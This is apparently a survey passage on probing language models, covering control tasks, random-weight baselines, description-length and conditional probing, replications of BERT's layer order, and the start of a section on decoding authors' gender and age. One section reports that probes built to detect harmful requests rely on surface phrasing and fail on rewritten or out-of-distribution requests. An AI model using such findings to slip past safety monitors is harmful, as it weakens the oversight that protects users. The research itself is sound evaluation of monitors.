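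The two groups interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the probe with one hidden layer often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" in a way that misrepresented the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this probe made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who chose the more selective probe would misread the model more often.

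The control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts GPT-2 itself for the tags. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That difference, its selectivity, would have ranked it last among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags are easy to learn wherever word identity is easy to read, so selectivity is safest for comparing similar probes on the same hidden states. Selectivity is also noisier than accuracy. Zhu and colleagues proved that the theoretical bound on its error is twice as wide, because it is a difference between two scores.

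Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. The general approach is to identify a feature that a probe could exploit and assign random labels based on that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect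 ranking scores 1.

### Random weights

Probing a copy of the model with random weights, as Jawahar and colleagues did, shows how much the architecture achieves without training. Zhang and Bowman used this control in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) for an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the random network scored only 3 points below the best trained model on parts of speech, and 8 points below it on supertagging, a choice among 1,327 detailed grammatical categories.

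The result changed when the probe was trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences. The best trained model lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging, while the random network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with plenty of data were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and probes on the random network did better than those on any trained one. The random network mixes neighbouring words into each vector but hasn't learned which details to discard, so a probe with enough examples can still identify those words.

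In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) made the comparison for BERT-base using a probe with one hidden layer. They first randomised the layers but kept the trained input vectors, and then randomised everything.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained input vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
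| Dependency parsing (correct labelled links) | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names (F1) | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Trained input vectors add 17 points to the probe's score for parts of speech, and trained layers add fewer than 4. For dependency parsing, trained layers add more than 22. A high part-of-speech score is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers learned to use context, and a high parsing score is much stronger evidence.

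Cao and colleagues also tried a different kind of probe, which switches off some of BERT's weights and trains a small classifier on the resulting output. On dependency parsing it scored 86.86 with trained BERT and 39.84 with all the weights random, so it was better at finding structure that BERT had learned and less able to learn the task by itself. In trained BERT, the weights left on were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for names. With random layers they were spread evenly, which suggests that the ordering comes from training.

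A model with random weights still carries information about which words are in its input. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* found that probes on randomly initialised multilingual models beat guessing the most common label but fell far below probes on trained models. They were as accurate as probes on the random models' input vectors, so the random layers had added nothing useful. A narrow gap between a trained and a random model may mean only that word identity is enough for the task.

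Adding a control task to this baseline can make the difference clearer. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network running on ELMo's input vectors. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but its selectivity fell from 31.4 to 20.6. The probe seems to rely much more on word identity in the untrained network.

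Testing a single random copy also doesn't show how much scores vary from copy to copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a probe on a completely random BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with non-trivial accuracy.

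*The Dead Salmons* recommends comparing a trained model with many copies that have random weights. If the trained model beats every one of 20 copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the paper's own analyses, some probing results that were well above chance were not clearly better than those from random networks. The test is practical even for large models because the copies need no training.

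### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needed far more data or a far larger network to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort in bits. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe that both of them have gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a label with a probability of one half costs one bit. Added up over all the labels, the cost is

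−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a hidden state and yᵢ its label. This is the cross-entropy that probe training already minimises. However, the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, and the full description length includes the cost of conveying one.

In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. It encodes the first block without any prediction, using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its probe to encode the next block. They retrain on the larger set and repeat the process until the receiver has all the labels. The sender never has to transmit the probe, but the early blocks take more bits if the probe needs many examples to learn the property.

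Encoding 1,000 labels with two equally likely values takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose that encoding them with probes on hidden states A and B takes the following numbers of bits.

| Labels in block | Cost per label with A | Total for A | Cost per label with B | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
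| 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| **1,000** | | **360** | | **450** |

Compression is the uncoded length of the labels divided by their coded length, which gives 1,000 / 360 = 2.8 for A and 1,000 / 450 = 2.2 for B. Both probes end with the same loss of 0.2 bits per label, so an ordinary evaluation of the final probes would show no difference between them. B's code is 90 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly.

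Compression also depends on dataset size. If the sender had another 1,000 labels to transmit at 0.2 bits each, compression would rise to 3.6 for A and 3.1 for B, even though the hidden states were the same. Compression figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same data divided into the same blocks.

The variational code charges for the probe directly:

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

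Here α is a distribution over possible probe weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is a narrower distribution that training finds. The KL term is the number of bits needed to describe β given α, and the expectation E is an average over weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes unnecessary neurons during training, so it shows how large a probe the task requires.

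They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with both codes, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

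At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar results, and its probes kept 33 to 75 neurons in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe size that separated the two tasks, whereas here training determined the size automatically.

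Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov compared real tags with random ones at layer 0 using ten probe designs. By their count, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of them, while description length gave the right result in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed. The scores were 97.48 and 97.31 with one seed, and 97.38 and 97.48 with another. Description length was always shorter for layer 1.

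Online code length also separates trained weights from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On edge-probing data, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% for parts of speech with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the code for the random weights was about 50% longer (294,000 bits against 192,000). For coreference, the code took 51,000 bits with the trained layer, 65,000 with the random layer and 60,000 with the input vectors alone. Coreference was therefore harder to learn from the random layer than from the input vectors, although the random layer's accuracy was slightly higher.

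### Correlated properties

A probe can often name a word's part of speech just by recognising the word. Many studies correct for this by subtracting the score of a probe on context-free word vectors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed how this subtraction can mislead. For example, the word alone might determine the tag in 90 cases out of 100, while a hidden state holds the tag only in the other 10. A probe on the hidden state would then score much lower than a probe on the word, so the difference would be negative even though the hidden state supplies the tags that depend on context.

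Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors at once. If B is the context-free vector and h the hidden state, the result is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and a vector of zeros fills the empty place. In the example, the result is 100 − 90 = 10 points. The hidden state gets credit for what it adds to the word and loses nothing for failing to repeat it.

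Hewitt and colleagues measured performance by how many bits of uncertainty about the label the probe removes. By simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech and its second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. The first layer still has a small advantage, but much of its apparent lead came from word identity, which largely resolves the question Hewitt and Liang left open.

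They found a larger effect in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model closely related to BERT. Subtraction showed information about parts of speech declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this decline was in information the input vectors already supplied, and that the information they lacked lasted into much deeper layers. The differences between layers shrank for dependency labels, and the results for names and sentiment did not change. The same cause may explain why Liu and colleagues' part-of-speech scores for BERT peak at layer 6 and then fall by almost a point.

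Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, handle correlated properties by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts a word's hidden state from known features of the word, using ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They measure the error as unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the prediction doesn't account for. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than the average vector. To measure what a set of features contributes, they remove it, refit the probe and see how much the error grows. If part of speech only mattered because it correlates with word identity, removing it would not increase the error while word identity was still among the features.

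For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The lexical features were fastText vectors, which represent words without context. The syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label, the depth of the parse tree and the word's depth in the tree. Removing the lexical features raised the error more than removing the syntactic ones at every layer. Removing only the syntactic features still raised the error, so the grammatical information that probes find in BERT is not entirely a by-product of word identity. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models they tested.

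Some of the loss could come from position rather than grammar, because the syntactic set also contained the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT receives each token's position as part of its input. Shen and colleagues also warn that a feature set's measured contribution depends on its size and richness, so the ranking of words above syntax is less certain than the finding that both contribute.

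A property can be easy to decode from a model's hidden states while accounting for little of their variation. In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But in an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden states from features such as these, removing the speaker's identity raised the error less than removing the phonetic features did.

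### Shallow word statistics

A probe's examples may differ in vocabulary or phrasing as well as in the property of interest. One check is an n-gram baseline, a classifier that uses only counts of words and short word sequences, not the hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the hidden states contributed anything more. Another check is to test the probe on examples from a different source, which may lack the same surface cues.

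In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied both checks to probes that detect harmful requests. They studied seven instruction-tuned language models, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained each probe on the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test examples from the same datasets as the training examples. An n-gram baseline scored 84% to 100% on the same kind of test, usually above 95%.

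For the second check, Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmless and one harmful dataset and tested them on three new ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, one probe's score fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. Across all models and training sets, scores ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 79.2% to 95.2% on Dolly, a collection of harmless requests.

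HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of requests it flagged, and a score of 29% is not worse than guessing in the usual sense. The probes were more likely to call a request harmless when its phrasing was unfamiliar. They might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones but with the threshold in the wrong place, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

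Rewritten requests provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the rewrites, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Single words mattered too, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

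These probes had learned the style of their training data. The hidden states may still contain a general representation of harm, because a probe can classify the training examples almost perfectly by style without using one. A fairer test would train the probe on harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing.

### The information-theoretic objection

Control tasks favour probes that cannot memorise, and description length charges for the size of the probe or the data it needs. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should not restrain the probe at all. They treated probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

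I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) never overestimates the information R carries about T. Better probes give closer estimates. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the property or the probe has just learned the task, and the most accurate probe is always the right choice.

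Their next step undermines the whole enterprise. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality they cannot hold more information about T than S does. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle it is possible to compute the sentence back from them. Applying the inequality again, in the other direction, gives

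I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three must be equal. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The same is true of any other model that gives every sentence a different output, even one with random weights. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar and nothing about BERT.

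Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on multilingual BERT with probes on fastText vectors in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes for each estimate of how much information a representation carries about the labels. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state, so BERT's gain over fastText was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT did worse than fastText by 4.2%. For dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, and its largest gain was 12.2%, in English.

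In theory, a hidden state that identifies its word contains at least as much information as a context-free vector for that word, so the negative results must come from probes that had limited training data and didn't extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues also averaged the vectors of each word's subwords, which may have put BERT at a disadvantage because averaging can obscure the information in the last subword in languages such as Finnish and Turkish.

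Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments could also mean that BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract. They thought future work should study ease of extraction but did not offer a way to measure it. Voita and Titov's description length is one such measure.

Hewitt and colleagues argued by analogy that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but the plain text is far more useful to a reader. Mutual information does not account for the effort of decryption. It likewise does not account for BERT's processing, which turns a sentence into vectors from which a simple classifier can read parts of speech.

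They used a quantity called V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes V can extract. The remaining uncertainty becomes

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[T] over all probes f in V,

where f(R)[T] is the probability that f gives to the correct label. The usable information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), with H_V(T) the lowest uncertainty that the family can reach without R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' proof applies. If V contains only linear probes, usable information can rise from one layer to the next, as probe scores do. Unlike description length, V-information doesn't take account of how many examples the probe needed.

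A probe's result is always relative to a family of probes, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. They cite Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which uses squared distances, as an example. Later researchers have tested other geometries for the same syntax trees, including a hyperbolic one.

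## Replications of the layer order, in BERT and in later models

The 2019 decoding studies led many researchers to believe that BERT handles syntax in its early layers and meaning in its late ones. Others have since re-run the original probes, changed the mix of test examples, and repeated the measurements in other languages and on much larger models. In BERT, roughly the same order usually appears when results are averaged over many examples, but it depends on which examples are included. In newer models, some kinds of grammatical information stay easy to decode from the first layers to the last, so meaning doesn't replace grammar in later layers.

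### Re-running the original probes

In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the sentence-level probes of Jawahar and colleagues and the edge probes of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They concluded that neither conclusively supports a separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers.

The published evidence for this layer order is thin. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the best layer averages 7.3 across the syntactic tasks and 8.6 across the semantic ones, but the semantic average drops to 7.75 without the replaced-word task. In BERT-large, six of the eight centres of gravity lie within about one layer of each other.

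Niu, Lu and Penn introduced GridLoc, a probe that accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. Position matters because a ten-token sentence gives BERT-base a grid of 130 hidden states, ten at each of thirteen levels, and a layer-by-layer score reduces each row of ten to one number. Jawahar and colleagues' probe used only the vector of the sentence-start marker, so it could miss information held elsewhere in the same layer. The layer a probe relies on most may also change during training or with different random starting weights, and a pattern that varies with the seed cannot be attributed to BERT itself.

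The GridLoc study found stronger regularities than the one between layer depth and type of knowledge. It still described BERT's organisation as having a linguistic basis, but suggested that layers alone could not explain it. The result leaves room for a weak order among the layers, but it undermines the practice of naming one layer as the place for syntax on the basis of a single run.

### Longer examples need higher layers

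A probe can label some examples using only a few neighbouring tokens, while others require information from distant parts of the sentence. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, suspected that this difference accounts for part of the apparent layer order. They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens of its marked spans. For a name, this is the length of the name, and for a dependency, it covers both linked spans and everything between them.

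One study probed BERT-base on seven of the eight original tasks, leaving out part of speech, and confirmed the earlier experimental findings. It then computed the expected layer separately for examples of different lengths. The expected layer rose for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations as longer examples were included. Context length is therefore a mediator, because the choice of task affects the length of the examples, which affects the expected layer.

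A mediator can reverse the order of two tasks. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| Context length | Dependencies: expected layer | Dependencies: share of examples | Entities: expected layer | Entities: share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 10% | 4 | 90% |
| Long | 6 | 90% | 7 | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | **5.7** | | **4.3** | |

Dependencies have a lower expected layer than entities at both lengths, but a higher one overall, because most of the dependencies are long and most of the entities are short. This is Simpson's paradox. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that it can happen with these two tasks in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of context lengths, but they appear to come later if all the dependencies have a context length of nine or more and all the entities have a context length of three to five.

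To compare two tasks fairly, they used a quantity called the natural direct effect, which gives both tasks the same mix of lengths:

NDE(t₁ → t₂) = Σ_c [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁),

where E(c, t) is the expected layer of task t for examples in length range c, and P(c | t₁) is the share of task t₁'s examples in that range. In the invented case, giving entities the same mix of lengths as dependencies raises their average to 6.7, one layer above dependencies. Among the real tasks, this correction made the gap between one pair more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank another by 86%, or 0.73 layers. Some pairs changed places depending on which task's mix of lengths was imposed on both.

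Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing a separate mix of lengths for each task. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a processing order directly from the expected layers. However, seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so about 96% of them could not be produced this way. Controlling for length can even bring the results closer to the classical order, in which a sentence is parsed before names are identified. In the original BERT-large results, entities came before dependencies, but within each length range dependencies came first. Constituents also came before semantic roles in every range, as in the classical pipeline, although an extreme mix of lengths could reverse them.

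Slobodkin and colleagues tested only context length and urged researchers to look for other mediators. An obvious candidate is the amount of training data, which differed greatly between the original edge-probing tasks.

### Dutch, German and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020, *What's so special about BERT's layers?*) tested whether the order is specific to English. They applied edge probing to BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and to multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The six Dutch datasets they used covered parts of speech, dependencies, names and coreference.

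Both models showed roughly the English order. The mixing weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then declined, and the peak always came earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggested that the upper layers turn abstractions back into specific tokens, as predicting a masked word requires, and that multilingual BERT may have to start this sooner because of its large vocabulary and many languages. For parts of speech and dependencies, a Wikipedia dataset and a newspaper dataset gave nearly the same curves, so genre made little difference.

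*A Matter of Framing* (2020) reports a similar order in multilingual BERT for English and German, though the German probes tend to draw on deeper layers. The order of the tasks seems more consistent across the two languages than the layer numbers are.

The Dutch experiments also exposed a weakness in cumulative scoring. A probe with access to more layers should never do worse than one with fewer, but some of the gains in later layers were negative, which de Vries and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. Negative gains in late layers lower the average used to calculate the expected layer, so overfitting can make a task appear to be solved earlier in the model than it is.

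De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging. They trained 26 probes, one for each of the thirteen levels of each model. All 26 gave the right tag for 85% of the test words, which left 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these difficult words, different tags followed different paths through the layers:

- Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rarely gain new members. Their scores rose for about six layers and then mostly levelled off.
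- The probes identified nouns and proper nouns early, and their scores stayed fairly stable, especially in multilingual BERT.
- Verbs kept improving for more layers than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs peaked and then declined. In the upper half of both models, the probes also confused nouns with adjectives much more often than in the lower half.

Results for single words could be even less orderly. In one sentence, *maar* ("but") is a conjunction, and the probes on the first and last layers of both models tagged it correctly. The BERTje probes tagged it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10, and the multilingual BERT probes did so from layer 3 to layer 7. For *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking"), the BERTje probes were correct at first, tagged the adjective as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and were then correct again.

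These cases make it harder to say that BERT "finds" the part of speech at a particular layer. Cumulative scoring does not show such lapses well, because its probe can still use the lower layers where the answer was easy to read. Single-layer probes show them, but a lapse may only mean that the information has become harder for that probe to extract. De Vries and colleagues recommended combining several layers instead of picking the one with the best overall score.

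### How a parse tree forms across layers

Different parts of syntax may also appear in a particular order across the layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines Hewitt and Manning's structural probe with the expected layer to find out which parts of a parse tree appear first. In "The concert caused a major stir", the large-scale structure links the main verb, "caused", to "concert" and "stir", and the small-scale structure links words within each phrase, such as "major" and "stir". A model might build the small-scale structure first, the large-scale structure first, or both at once.

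The experiment used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences labelled by an automatic parser. At each layer, a structural probe predicted the distances between words from a learned mixture of that layer and all the layers below it. The researchers built a complete tree from these distances, then scored the large-scale and small-scale links separately. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, and in all four sentence types they tested, the links to the main verb had the highest expected layer. BERT's parse trees thus seem to form from the bottom up, with phrases appearing before the clause that joins them.

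This is the clearest evidence for a sequence of any kind in BERT, since it compares parts of the same trees using the same probe. Context length may still be a confound, however, because links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that longer dependencies have higher expected layers. Comparing phrase links and verb links of equal length would separate the two explanations.

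A second experiment related this sequence to BERT's predictions. In sentences such as "The authors beside the chef avoid spicy dishes", the verb must agree with "authors", not the nearer noun "chef". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 984 of 1,000 examples. *Derivational Probing* reports that the large-scale structure formed at different layers in successes and failures, even when the final tree was correct, and suggests that some layers are best for forming this structure. For BERT-base, the comparison rests on only 16 failures. It is also a correlation, since nobody changed the layers at which the structure formed to see whether agreement errors would follow.

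### Grammar and word identity in 25 models

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models in their database fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, possibly because researchers had become more aware of the limits of probing.

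Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested a much wider range of 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions. They covered English and, with fewer models, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

They probed for each word's lemma and inflection. The lemma is the word's dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" share a lemma. The inflection is its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, so "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. For each layer, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 64 hidden units. They also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only for inflection, because there were thousands of lemmas.

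In English, linear probes predicted inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every layer, and their selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy was slightly lower in Turkish, at 0.85 to 0.92. The neural network probe did no better than the linear probe, which suggests that the models encode inflection linearly at every layer.

For lemmas, by contrast, linear accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, it dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25, but in Russian it was still 0.6 to 0.8 in the deeper layers. Selectivity for lemmas was near zero, as expected, because a probe mostly has to learn lemmas word by word, just as it learns the labels of a control task. For inflection, a probe can learn a general pattern and apply it to many words.

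The neural network recovered more lemmas than the linear probe, and its accuracy declined less steeply, so later layers still contain much of the word identity that linear probes miss, in a more complex form. It is hard to tell how much, because some of the network's advantage may come from memorisation. Li and Subramani found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones, as Hewitt and Liang had found for ELMo.

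The flat curve for inflection also depends on the probe. The random forests scored only 0.65 to 0.90, and their accuracy declined with depth. The linear result is more convincing evidence that the information is present, because one successful probe is enough to show that a property is decodable. But a study using only random forests might have reported that later layers gradually lose grammatical information.

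These results fit poorly with the idea that models process syntax in one stage and then move on from it. They are weaker evidence about when syntax first appears, because inflection is often visible in the word itself, as in the "-ed" of "walked". They don't test the second half of the old summary, because a model can identify either property without working out what the sentence means.

### Where meaning becomes strongest

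Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared syntax and sentence meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

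Their main measure doesn't require a trained probe. Each original sentence has a counterpart with the same grammar. If a layer represents syntax, two originals that are nearest neighbours should have counterparts that are also close to each other. The measure is 0 when the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and 1 when the nearest neighbours always match. Using paraphrases as the counterparts gives the same measure for meaning.

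For syntax, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the sentence vector kept its tokens in order. For meaning, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell again only at the last layer. The smaller models Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the similarity for meaning rose earlier and then dipped. Acevedo and colleagues considered this a partial confirmation of the pipeline. Syntax comes early and meaning later, but syntax remains strong while meaning builds up.

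They also found that information about grammar and meaning is partly separable. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar, then subtracted each sentence vector's component along that average. A linear classifier's best accuracy at naming the sequence of parts of speech fell from 85% to 10%. Subtracting a similar component for meaning, obtained by averaging the vectors of translations into six languages, left the accuracy at 85%. The correct paraphrase was among the three nearest neighbors for 85% of sentences before any subtraction, 66% after subtracting the meaning component, and 90% after subtracting the grammar component.

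Part of the difference in timing comes from the design. Paraphrases use different words in a different order, so their vectors are bound to differ in the early layers, before the model has combined the words. But single words already reveal much of a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The sentences also had at most ten words, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-distance syntax.

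Other evidence suggests that BERT's layer numbers are a poor guide to other architectures, and that the middle of BERT may not correspond to the middle of Llama. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tracked how the main directions of variation in the hidden states change from layer to layer in 31 models. The path of these directions bends most sharply about 56% of the way up in BERT-like embedding models, but 78% of the way up in general-purpose language models that process text from left to right. The researchers didn't label these changes as syntactic or semantic, so their results don't show which layers hold either kind of information.

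Even in BERT, a property that links grammar to meaning can appear in early layers. An argument structure construction is a sentence pattern with a meaning of its own. In "She baked him a cake", for example, the pattern conveys that the cake was meant for him. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish four such constructions from layer 2 onward, whether they used the vector of the subject, the verb or the object.

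### Decodable, first decodable and computed

"BERT does syntax early" can mean that syntax is decodable in the early layers, that it first becomes decodable there, or that those layers compute it. The replications support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

It is well established that probes can decode grammatical properties from particular layers, across languages, architectures and model sizes. They can decode inflection from nearly every layer tested. Because decodability is so widespread, it is weak evidence that these properties emerge in a particular order across layers.

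Some evidence supports the claim that grammar becomes decodable before meaning. The average order reappears in Dutch and German, small phrases precede clauses in BERT, and paraphrases become similar only after the early layers of DeepSeek-V3. However, the exact layer depends on the probe, the length of the examples, how much context they need, and the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared part-of-speech probes on BERT with probes on randomised copies, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better. The other layers still contained part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the token vectors and survived a pass through random layers.

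None of these replications establishes that a layer computes the property a probe finds there. A transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so information from earlier layers can pass through largely unchanged. A high inflection score at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 could be due entirely to the first few layers, or to the spelling of the word. A rise in the score at a layer is better evidence that the layer did something, though the layer may only have made existing information easier to extract. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their classifiers detect correlations, not causal mechanisms. Only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review intervened on a model to test for such mechanisms. Penn, who had questioned the pipeline in 2022, has since co-written a paper with one such test. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) remove selected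 tokens at early and late layers of BERT and interpret the results as support for syntax before meaning.

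## Decoding an author's gender and age

Annotators can label a verb by reading the sentence, but an author's gender and age are facts from outside the text. A probe can predict them only if people of different genders and ages write differently, or about different things, and the hidden states preserve those differences. On text by real people, probe scores range from slightly above chance to about 80 out of 100, and they vary less across layers than scores for grammar. Most near-perfect scores in recent work come from artificial text.

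Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovered demographic information about authors from the intermediate representations of neural text classifiers. They then tried to remove it by adversarial training, which penalises a network when a second classifier can predict the trait from its representations. The second classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier they trained afterwards on the same representations was substantially more accurate.

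### SocioProbe

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kind of information in pretrained language models, mainly RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used English texts from four websites.

| Texts | Trait | Texts available | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | age | 5,269 | 52% under 35, 48% over 45 |
| Trustpilot reviews | gender | 5,349 | 50% men |
| Facebook posts by members of Congress | gender | 510,135 | 75% men |
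| Facebook posts by other public figures | gender | 133,017 | 33% men |
| Fitocracy posts | gender | 318,535 | 55% men |
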